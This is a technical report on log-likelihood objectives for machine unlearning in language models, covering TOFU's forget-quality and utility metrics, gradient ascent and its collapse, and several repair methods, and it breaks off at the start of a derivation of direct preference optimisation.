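# Log-Likelihood Objectives for Unlearning in Language Models: Penalising Forget-Set Answers, Keeping Retain-Set Performance and Training Refusals

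## Forget sets, answer likelihoods and how forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some part of its training data no longer affects its output. For large language models, the usual approach is a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) with a loss function designed to make certain answers less probable and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training with these loss functions raises or lowers the logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood.

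One motive for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals request the erasure of their personal data, and *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), traces much of the interest in unlearning to rules of this kind. Another motive is copyright, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. The legal pressure is still unsettled. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the decision was later set aside after a court challenge, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026). A third motive is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aims to remove knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

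### Retraining as the standard

The forget set contains the prompts and answers whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the data on which the model should perform as well as before. The cleanest way to honour a removal request is to train a new model from scratch without the forget set. This retrained model is the usual standard for success because the forgotten data had no influence on it. Under Xu and colleagues' strict definition, unlearning is exact only if the unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution over the random choices made in training, and agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish that.

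Retraining for every request is too expensive in practice. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *MUSE* that the GDPR sets a 30-day limit, so two requests made 31 days apart would each need a full training run. A model may also have learned the same fact from many documents, and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, doubt that anyone could find them all in a pre-training corpus. Researchers therefore approximate the retrained model and compare against a real one only in experiments small enough to make retraining affordable.

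Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) rejected the standard itself in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They wanted the new output to differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer, and they accepted blank space or nonsense as a good result. They focused mainly on harmful replies, for which they assumed that developers had examples of bad answers but none of good ones. Maximising the difference makes sense for stopping an output, but it fits a privacy request less well.

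### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question *x*, it produces a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Given the question and that first token, it produces probabilities for the second, and so on. The probability of a whole answer *y* with *T* tokens is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

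Suppose the question is which genre an author writes in, and the answer has three tokens: "Historical", "Fiction" and a full stop. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.36.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so here it is −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token, in this case 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11. An answer the model is certain to give has an NLL of zero. The NLL grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and an NLL of 10 means a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Ordinary training lowers the NLL of answers in the training data, while unlearning is meant to raise it for answers in the forget set.

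Long answers get low probabilities even when the model is confident at every step. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each, for example, multiply to 0.12. The usual fix is to divide the NLL by the number of tokens, *T*, or, equivalently, to take the *T*-th root of the probability. For the three-token answer, this gives an average NLL of 0.34 and a length-normalised probability of 0.71. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, train with the per-token average, whereas Yao and colleagues sum the token losses, so a long answer affects the model more than a short one.

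Both groups compute the loss on the answer tokens only. The model still receives the question as context for every answer token, but the question's own tokens add nothing to the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, this trains the model to answer questions without training it to predict them. The choice matters more in unlearning, because a loss on the full text would also train the model to treat "What genre of books does" as unlikely, and those words begin many questions the model should still answer well. Yao and colleagues report that restricting the loss to the answer worked much better than applying it to the prompt and answer together.

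If the retrained model is the standard, the NLL of a forgotten answer should rise to the retrained model's level and no further. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to miss this target. An NLL that stays too low shows that the model still retains the answer. An abnormally high NLL also reveals private information, because if a model assigns one person's record a much higher NLL than comparable records it was never trained on, that record has evidently been singled out. Pushing the model as far as possible from the old answer can therefore defeat the purpose when the goal is privacy.

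### One objective in two parts

Nearly every method in this report minimises a loss of the same form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights. The forget term is computed on the forget set and the retain term on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. Ren and colleagues write the objective this way. Xu and colleagues give each term its own coefficient and optionally add a penalty for moving the model's weights far from their starting values. The methods differ mainly in their forget term.

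λ, the weight on the retain term, sets how heavily the loss penalises damage to retain-set performance. In the simplest case, the forget term is minus the NLL of the forget-set answer, and the retain term is the ordinary NLL of a retain-set answer. Suppose these NLLs start at 1.02 and 0.30, and an update would raise them to 3.00 and 0.60. The model would forget more but also get worse at what it should keep. With λ = 1, the loss falls from −0.72 to −2.40, so training favours the update. With λ = 10, the loss rises from 1.98 to 3.00, so training avoids it. Someone has to choose λ, because the mathematics doesn't determine the right value.

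The forget term also reflects a choice about how the model should respond to questions from the forget set. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into untargeted and targeted unlearning. Untargeted unlearning aims to remove the old answer without specifying a replacement. In targeted unlearning, the developer chooses a replacement, such as "I don't know", and trains the model to give it.

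Untargeted methods usually try to match the retrained model, and Yuan and colleagues doubt that this is a desirable goal. They tested a model retrained without part of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, on the questions left out. When asked about the parents of one such author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model described the father as a renowned makeup artist and the mother as a research scientist, but in the data he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74% of the model's answers on the forget set as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. People who ask for their data to be erased may object to a model inventing details about them.

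The objection is a strong one, but it applies to the standard and does not show that the methods fail to meet it. Any score that rewards resemblance to a retrained model also tends to penalise targeted unlearning. A retrained model guesses, while a model trained to say "I don't know" does not, so the latter scores lower even when it does exactly what its developers intended. Xu and colleagues also point out that a refusal does not show whether the information has been removed from the weights.

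### TOFU

Most experiments on these losses use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, or 4,000 in total. Their first attempt used a loose prompt and produced profiles that were too similar. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often included words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". For the final version, the researchers therefore fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

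The authors in TOFU are invented, so a model can learn about them only by fine-tuning on the benchmark. Repeating that step without some of the authors takes little compute and provides the missing standard for comparison. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98. TOFU has three forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, which cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, and the rest is the retain set. TOFU also requires that the compute used for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set.

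This control makes the setup less realistic. A model may store facts learned in a few passes of fine-tuning differently from facts learned over months of pre-training, and Maini and colleagues list this among their limitations.

### The truth ratio

To score forgetting, TOFU compares how probable the model finds a correct answer with how probable it finds wrong ones. The exact wording from the training data would be a poor test, because fine-tuning inflates the probability of that wording in particular. GPT-4 therefore supplied a paraphrase of each correct answer and five false answers in the same style. For an author of historical fiction, the paraphrase reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false versions ends in "Romance". The truth ratio is

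R = (average length-normalised probability of the false answers) ÷ (length-normalised probability of the paraphrased correct answer)

Suppose the original model gives the paraphrased correct answer a likelihood of 0.60 and the five false answers 0.10, 0.08, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.12. The false answers average 0.10, so R is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, and the correct answer is clearly more likely than the false ones. A retrained model might give the paraphrase 0.30 and the false answers 0.33, 0.27, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.36. The false answers now average 0.30, so R is 1 and the correct answer is only as likely as the average false one.

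Truth ratios from different papers may not be comparable, because the definition varies. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework that collects unlearning methods and metrics, divides the probability of the correct paraphrase by the sum of the correct and false probabilities. On the numbers above, the original model scores 0.86 and the retrained one 0.50, so a high value indicates knowledge of the answer, whereas in TOFU's formula it indicates ignorance.

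### Forget quality

A single truth ratio reveals little, since a retrained model will favour the right answer to some questions by luck. TOFU's forget quality therefore compares the unlearned and retrained models' distributions of ratios. The evaluator computes R for every forget-set question under both models and draws a cumulative curve for each, showing the share of questions at or below each value of R. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the curves, D, and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from one distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and a high value means that the test detects no significant difference between the two sets of ratios. The customary threshold is 0.05. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, which puts the threshold at about −1.3 and a perfect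 score at 0.

With *n* questions for each model, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out as

p = 2 · exp(−n · D²)

with values above 1 counted as 1. The number of questions sits in the exponent, so the same gap gives very different scores on different forget sets. The table sets a fixed gap of 0.2 beside the scores that Maini and colleagues measured for a Llama 2 model before any unlearning.

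| Forget set | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Measured p-value, nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A gap of 0.2 passes comfortably on the smallest set and fails badly on the other two. Solving the formula for the measured gaps in the last column gives roughly 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33, so the score looks least bad where the two models differed most. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude". Scores from different forget sets are therefore not comparable. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for removing people from models that handle both text and images, drops the p-value for similar reasons and uses a distance between the two distributions.

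The test has the advantage of needing only one retrained model, whereas a rival scheme from a 2023 competition required more than 500 copies. It also gave high p-values, from 0.77 to 0.99, when Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with each other on forget-set questions. High values are correct here because none of these models had been trained on the forget-set authors.

A high value does not prove that two models are the same. The test may have had too little data to find a difference, as the 1% row shows. The score is also based on a ratio, which a broken model can get right. If a model gives correct and false answers the same tiny probability, R is close to 1, much as for a model that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues warn about this, but not every broken model scores well. In their checks, a model with random weights scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against the model retrained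 for the 10% set.

A low value also does not prove that a model remembers. The same checks included a Llama 2 model that had never trained on TOFU and so had nothing to forget. It scored 0.165 on the 1% set, 0.030 on the 5% set and 0.003 on the 10% set, falling below the threshold on the last two. It did not know the facts, but unlike the retrained model, it had not been trained on TOFU's style of answer, and the test detects any difference between the two models.

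Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found more direct evidence of the gap between score and behaviour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on TOFU, then unlearned the 1% set by gradient ascent, which raises the NLL of the forget-set answers. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on the logarithmic scale, but the model still recited answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Because −5.03 is still far from a pass, the case shows only that the score can improve without visible forgetting.

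On the 10% set, Cho and colleagues found that one method, the inverted hinge loss, reached near-optimal forget quality and kept the model useful by TOFU's measure. They then asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Three models retrained with different random seeds gave "a professional videographer" NLLs of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4. The unlearned model gave it 181.6, and its most likely reply was the word "the" over and over. Forget quality did not detect this difference, though it is obvious from the output, because it only compares six prepared answers per question.

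### Model utility

TOFU's second score covers everything outside the forget set. It draws on the retain set, on questions about real authors, and on general facts about the world, a sequence that moves step by step away from the forgotten material. On each of these the evaluator takes three measurements:

- the probability of the correct answer, length-normalised on the retain set and taken as a share among multiple-choice options on the other two;
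- ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that turn up in the right order in the model's own reply;
- the truth ratio, rescaled as 1 − R with a floor of zero, so that a high value means a preference for the truth.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, or nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single very low score pulls it down sharply. If a model scores 0.6 on eight results and 0.05 on the ninth, the eight reciprocals add up to 13.3 and the ninth is 20, so model utility is 9 ÷ 33.3, or about 0.27. The plain mean would be 0.54, which would hide the low score. But model utility is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that scores about 0.27 on all nine would get the same result.

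Maini and colleagues intend forget quality and utility to be read together, so that a low utility score reveals when a model has high forget quality only because it has stopped working properly. None of the four methods they first tested did well on both. The nine measurements behind utility exclude the forget set, so the score doesn't fall if a model produces nonsense only when asked about a forgotten author. ROUGE recall also ignores any text that follows a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues show an unlearned model that gets a perfect score for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeating "work" until it reaches the length limit.

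### Other benchmarks

Three other test sets are common in the literature. MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, tests the removal of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books against six criteria, including verbatim copying, privacy leakage and how well a model performs after repeated removal requests. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people that models acquired in pre-training. It supplies no forget or retain text for training and checks the result with 13,131 probes, more than half of them adversarial.

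## Lowering the likelihood of forget-set answers by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest forget term. It raises the NLL of forget-set answers instead of lowering it, as ordinary training would. Most later losses in this field are meant to fix problems with GA.

The name describes the update. The gradient of the NLL shows how fast the NLL would rise as each weight increases. Ordinary training steps against the gradient, and GA steps along it:

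θ ← θ + η · ∇NLL(y | x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the same update as a loss to minimise:

L_GA(θ) = average of ln p(y | x) over the forget set

This is minus the average NLL. The idea is that training the original model lowered the NLL on the forget set and the retain set together, so raising it on the forget set should roughly undo that part of the training and leave something close to the retrained model.

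### The push on a single token

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ Σ exp(z_j)

For an unwanted token u, the logarithm of the probability is z_u − ln Σ exp(z_j). Its derivative is 1 − p_u with respect to the token's own logit and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. One step of GA therefore has two effects:

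- the unwanted token's logit falls by η(1 − p_u);
- every other token's logit rises by η · p_i.

Suppose the question is again which genre an author writes in, the unwanted first token is "Historical", and the only alternatives are "Romance" and "Fantasy". The table shows the effect of gradient ascent steps with η = 1 on a model that remembers the answer well and on one that has almost forgotten it.

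| | Historical (unwanted) | Romance | Fantasy | NLL of "Historical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well remembered | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| After one step | 0.884 | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Almost forgotten | 0.010 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 4.6 |
| After one step | 0.002 | 0.877 | 0.121 | 6.3 |
| After three steps | 0.00005 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 10.0 |

Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit least when the model gives that token a high probability. When "Historical" has a probability of 0.9, one step lowers its logit by only 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the logit falls by 0.99, and the NLL rises about 90 times as much as it does at 0.9.

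Ordinary training has the same factor, 1 − p, but there it shrinks towards 0 as the model learns a token and p approaches 1. Under GA, p approaches 0 as training progresses, so the factor grows towards 1 and stays close to it. The loss also has no minimum, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches 0. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a comparison of 14 unlearning methods, leaves out plain GA for this reason, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

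### The squeezing effect

In the almost-forgotten case, "Romance" gained the most probability, although the loss does not target it. "Fantasy" lost probability even though its logit rose by 0.198, because the logit of "Romance" rose by 0.792. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect, a term from a paper with Danica Sutherland earlier that year. In the thesis's simplified model, where only the last layer changes, the unwanted token is guaranteed to become less likely, and whichever other token was already the most likely is guaranteed to become more likely.

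In the softmax formula, a token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the denominator grows. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also observes that gradient ascent can suppress an answer by raising the logits of other tokens. The exponential function is steepest at the largest logit, so raising the most likely token's logit enlarges the denominator fastest.

According to Ren, the squeeze is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pre-trained models usually do, and stronger still when the unwanted token is already improbable. The table is consistent with this, since "Fantasy" gained slightly while the answer was still probable and lost heavily once the answer had become improbable. Continuing GA after an answer has gone therefore has little further effect on the answer but keeps changing what the model produces instead. If the most probable token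 at each position is a line break or a space, the squeeze would make it even more probable, which may partly explain why models trained with GA so often end up repeating themselves.

### Training on bad examples only

Yao and colleagues were among the first to apply GA to large language models. They were more interested in stopping bad behaviour with few resources than in deleting data. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs examples of good answers, which people have to write or rate. Bad answers are easier to get, from user complaints or from testers who deliberately provoke the model. If a pre-trained model without safety training is likely to begin its reply to a violent question with "Gun" or "Poison", GA can directly lower the probability of those tokens, without anyone deciding what the model should have answered.

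They knew that gradient ascent (GA) was considered crude in work on smaller classifiers, but expected large language models to have enough capacity to tolerate it. In their first trial, they applied plain GA to OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using harmful question-answer pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. After about 200 batches, the loss on these pairs had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered the same questions with whitespace. By then it also failed on harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it kept repeating "### Answer:".

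An NLL of 60 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the model had practically no chance of producing the answers in the forget set. But the loss only measures those wordings, and a harmful reply can be worded in many other ways. Yao and colleagues concluded that the loss was a poor guide to success, and they kept training for three to five times as many batches after it had reached an abnormally high level.

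Their full method adds two terms to GA:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

L_fgt is the GA loss, and the ε values are weights. L_nor keeps the model close to the original on normal prompts, using a KL penalty explained in the section on the retain set. L_rdn, the random-mismatch term, pairs each harmful question with answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Ordinary training on these pairs teaches the model to reply to harmful questions with grammatical but unrelated sentences.

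### Why a random answer might help

A model can stop producing an unwanted answer by forgetting its content or by losing the ability to write coherent text. Yao and colleagues included the mismatch term partly to make the second outcome less likely, by training the model on grammatical but irrelevant sentences.

The other reason is that GA has little effect when gradients are small. If *g* is the gradient of the NLL of the unwanted answer, a GA step with learning rate η raises that NLL by about η‖g‖². With the mismatch term, the rise becomes η‖g‖² − η g·g_rdn, where g_rdn is the gradient for the random answer. Suppose η is 1, *g* has length 0.01, and g_rdn has length 1 and points the opposite way. GA alone raises the NLL by 0.0001, and the two terms together raise it by 0.0101. If g_rdn is at right angles to *g*, it adds nothing, and if it points the same way, it works against forgetting.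 The authors only hoped that the gradients for some random answers would point in a useful direction.

The softmax arithmetic gives some support to that hope, at least for the first token of the answer. Ordinary training on a random token lowers the unwanted token's logit by η · p_u, which is large when GA's reduction of η(1 − p_u) is small. With equal weights, the two reductions add up to exactly η, whatever the unwanted token's probability. The random token's logit rises by η, and the changes to all other logits cancel. In the almost-forgotten example, choosing "Fantasy" as the random token changes the probabilities to 0.003 for "Historical", 0.594 for "Romance" and 0.403 for "Fantasy". "Romance", the most likely token, therefore loses probability, whereas it gained probability under GA alone.

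Ren finds the same cancellation when training raises one answer and lowers another for the same prompt, but only the first tokens of the two answers share the same context. Later tokens follow different words, so their gradients no longer cancel fully, and the squeeze can build up again over the rest of the answer.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested the method on two OPT models and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, aiming to reduce harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations. They used a moderation model to check the replies to 200 prompts for harm. To test copyright, they first fine-tuned the models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then prompted them with 200 characters from the book and checked whether the continuation resembled the original. To test hallucination, they used misleading questions with false answers and counted a reply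 as hallucinated if it was clearly more similar to the false answer than to the true one. The "GA" column below includes the penalty on normal prompts and leaves out only the mismatch term. Diversity is the share of different tokens in the output, so a value near zero means the output repeats the same few tokens.

| Llama 2 7B | Original | GA | GA with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 54% | 2% | 1% |
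| Diversity | 0.355 | 0.953 | 0.240 |
| Harry Potter leak rate | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Diversity | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Hallucination rate | 49.5% | 13% | 11.5% |
| Diversity | 0.435 | 0.035 | 0.009 |

Unlearning also lowered the rate on harmful prompts outside the forget set, from 51.5% to 1% with GA and 3% with mismatch. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary books barely changed the rates, so further training alone does not explain the drop.

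The diversity scores show that the completions on the Harry Potter prompts were mostly a single repeated character. The answers to the misleading questions were also close to pure repetition. A model that repeats one character isn't inventing facts, so some of the remaining 13% may come from how the similarity score treats nonsense. Llama 2 with GA did give varied output on the harmful prompts, but the paper describes the replies across its models as mostly whitespace or nonsensical strings.

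The case for random mismatch is weaker than the rates suggest. On harmful prompts, it raised the diversity of OPT-1.3B's output from 0.118 to 0.832 but lowered the diversity of Llama 2's. Across three models and three tasks, mismatch improved the score that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gave to replies to normal prompts in only four cases out of nine. In one of the four, OPT-1.3B scored higher after unlearning than before, which the authors attribute to random variation in sampling. If chance can produce a difference that large, it could also explain most of the other differences between GA and mismatch.

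The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the mismatch term, because other settings changed along with it. For Llama 2 on harmful prompts, the weight on the GA term was 0.05 without the mismatch term and 2 with it. For OPT-1.3B, the learning rate was ten times lower with the mismatch term.

### Is nonsense an acceptable answer?

Yao and colleagues defended the nonsensical output. They argued that a developer with only bad examples has no information about what a good answer looks like, so training can at most stop the bad ones. They thought this should come first when money is short, because a harmful reply does more damage than a helpful one can make up for. For example, a user who gets one bad answer among hundreds may stop trusting the model. They also preferred no answer to a wrong one, and criticised a rival method for removing knowledge of Harry Potter because it might lead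 the model to call him an actor or a writer.

Judged by harmful rate, gradient ascent (GA) compared well with RLHF. On OPT-1.3B, full RLHF reduced the rate from 47% to 4%, while GA reduced it to 1% in about 2% of the computing time. But a blank reply counts as a success under this measure, and GA's output was mostly repeated characters, with a diversity score of 0.118 compared with 0.868 for the RLHF model's more varied text. The comparison supports GA for someone who only wants to stop harmful replies, but it is weak evidence of which model people would rather use.

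One of their own experiments weakens the argument further. They replaced the random answers in the mismatch term with a single fixed sentence, "I can't assist it." The harmful rate on OPT-1.3B was again 1%, and diversity rose to 0.864. Writing one sentence doesn't require paying human writers, so even a developer with no good examples could avoid the nonsense. They also suggested detecting nonsense after the model produces it and showing the user a standard refusal instead, which hides the nonsense without changing the model.

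### Why the model collapses

Yao and colleagues had seen plain GA ruin a model's answers to harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues measured how this happens over time and named it catastrophic collapse. They ran GA with no other loss term on TOFU's 5% forget set for ten passes through the data. Model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell as well. The model's predictions moved further and further from those of the original, and its answers ended up as gibberish.

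Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the nearly constant push that gradient ascent (GA) applies to the weights. In a simple classifier whose logits are a weight matrix times a feature vector *x*, the numbers that represent the input, the gradient for the unwanted label's weights is (1 − p)x, where p is the label's probability. Once the label is improbable, this gradient is nearly *x*, so every further step moves the weights by about η‖x‖, where η is the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues call this linear divergence because the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The weights may pass near those of the retrained model early on, but GA keeps moving them.

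The same calculation shows why other answers get worse. The weights are shared, so a step that lowers a label's logit for one input also changes that logit for any input with overlapping features. If two questions have feature vectors of length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, each step on one of them shifts the logit for the other by half as much. A few steps do little harm, but several hundred that never get smaller can outweigh what the model had learned. This is an explanation by analogy, since a large language model is not a linear classifier, but it fits the observed order of events.

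Zhang and colleagues regard some divergence as unavoidable, since unlearning has to reverse earlier training, and see its speed as the real problem. Their negative preference optimisation, discussed with related losses in the next section, shrinks the gradient as the answer becomes unlikely. *BLADE* (2026) instead replaces the NLL with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and raises that entropy only to a set level below the maximum. This bounds both the loss and its gradient.

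### No signal to stop

If GA passes close to the retrained model before it diverges, a developer might be able to stop it there. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that this is much harder than it sounds. They used image classifiers small enough that they could train 100 retrained models and compare them with 100 unlearned ones. They tried GA alone and combined with ordinary training on the retain set, over many learning rates and training lengths. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it.

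Some runs appeared to succeed, particularly when the forget set held only ten random images. But finding them required the right learning rate and stopping point, and the only way to identify either was to compare with retrained models, which nobody has in practice. Different examples also reached their targets at different times, so no single stopping point would have suited them all. With enough runs, picking the best one afterwards can make GA look effective by luck.

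They also question whether unlearning should raise the loss at all. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on other unseen data. For 400 random images, the chance that its accuracy on the two differs by at least ten percentage points is below 0.1%. A good classifier will still label most of the forgotten images correctly after retraining, so a method that drives down performance on them moves the model away from the retrained one.

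With correlated data, GA can even start off in the wrong direction, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove for a form of logistic regression. To see why, suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 210 of which support the same feature, and the forget set contains 100 examples, 10 of which support it. The feature's share of the data is 210 ÷ 1,000, or 0.210, in the original training and 200 ÷ 900, or 0.222, after retraining without the forget set, so its weight should go up slightly. GA combined with retain-set training instead subtracts the forget-set average from the retain-set average, giving 200 ÷ 900 − 10 ÷ 100, or 0.122. This lowers the weight, so leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

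The general concern still applies, although none of these experiments involved a language model and forget sets about particular people or books are not random samples. On the BBC articles in MUSE, a Llama 2 model retrained without the forget set scores 33.1 for knowledge of it, while the GA model scores 0 on both the forget set and the retain set. The retrained model can presumably guess some answers or work them out from related articles.

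### Smoothed gradient ascent

In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) keep GA but try to steer it by pairing each forget-set example with several "normal" ones, either similar questions from the retain set or harmless text written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate, *r*, determines how the training signal is divided among them. With K examples in all, the forget-set example gets a weight of −(1 − r(K − 1)/K) and each normal example gets −r/K. The model unlearns examples with negative weights and learns those with positive weights.

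At *r* = 0 this is plain GA. With one forget-set example, four normal ones and *r* = −0.8, the weights are −1.64 and +0.16, so the model unlearns the forget-set example more strongly and also learns from the normal ones. With a positive *r*, it also unlearns the normal examples a little. The paper derives a formula for the rate *r* that keeps the combined update as small as possible, but this value changes at every step, so in practice the paper fixes *r* at the start and tries several values.

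Smoothing changes the direction of the update without putting a floor under the loss, because the GA term is still there and a negative *r* makes it larger. The results look like those of a partial repair:

- **TOFU, 1% forget set.** On OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.054 with GA to 0.40 with the best rate. On Llama 2 it stayed at 0.007 when the normal examples came from the retain set, but reached 0.27 with examples from GPT-4o-mini. Phi-1.5B, another small model, did worse with the GPT examples.
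- **Harry Potter.** The test here was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average NLL per token. GA raised it from 16 to about 10⁷¹ on OPT-2.7B, an average NLL of 164 for every token of ordinary prose. Smoothing brought it down to about 670,000 at best, still far too high for a usable model. On Llama 2, where GA had done less damage, perplexity fell from 47 to 11, close to the original 9.
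- **MUSE news.** Knowledge of the retain set rose from 0 to 1.95, against 55.0 for the retrained model. The authors count this as a pass because their criterion is only that the score should not be zero.

The best rate differed between models and between sources of normal examples, and it was picked after the scores were known. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn about this practice, so a developer without a retrained model for comparison should expect worse results.

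### Memorising in order to forget

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, dropped ascent altogether. They first train the original model to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary training together with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set unchanged. Then they move the weights the other way:

θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorised)

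If a weight is 2.0 in the original model and 2.1 after memorising, α = 4 gives 2.0 + 4 × (−0.1), or 1.6. The idea builds on earlier work on task vectors, which found that subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning on a task makes a model worse at that task. The method relies on the model responding roughly linearly to small changes in its weights.

The method replaces the unstable process of gradient ascent with ordinary training in the memorising stage. This training does not diverge, because its loss cannot fall below zero and its gradients shrink as the loss falls. The developer then sets α, which controls how far the weights move in the forgetting direction. Trying another value of α takes about a second for a 7-billion-parameter model and needs no further training.

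The gain over GA was large on MUSE. With α = 4, Llama 2 scored 54.9 for knowledge of the retain set, almost the same as the retrained model's 55.0, whereas it scored 0 after GA. The improvement was smaller on TOFU, where forget quality rose from 0.014 with GA to 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and model utility was slightly higher than in the original model.

The method still doesn't reproduce the retrained model, as the MUSE results for different values of α show.

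| Llama 2 7B on MUSE news | Forget-set knowledge | Retain-set knowledge | Privacy leakage (target −5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| GA | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| α = 1 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| α = 4 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| α = 8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

At α = 1, knowledge of the forget set is close to the retrained model's, but the privacy score shows that the articles are still easy to recognise as training data. The privacy score crosses zero between α = 4 and α = 8, where knowledge of the forget set is almost zero, well below the retrained model's. No value of α in the table satisfies both criteria.

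Huang and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods move the weights. Memorising moved them in almost exactly the opposite direction to negative preference optimisation, which is itself a form of weighted ascent, and their own method moved them in a similar direction to negative preference optimisation. They therefore answer their title's question by concluding that a method can move the weights in roughly the same direction without ascent. Deciding how far to move them is as hard as before, though with α, trying different distances takes much less compute.

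## Penalties that fade as the answer becomes unlikely

Gradient ascent (GA) keeps changing the weights at almost full strength after the unwanted answer has become unlikely, and the model eventually collapses. One remedy is to multiply each GA step by a number that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. A loss whose gradient fades this way is said to saturate. The best-known example is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which takes its multiplier from a method for training chatbots on human preferences.

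### From preferences to a penalty

That method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt: y₊, which people preferred, and y₋, which they rejected. Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. If R is the reward, p₀ the original model and β the cost of moving away from it, the best possible model is

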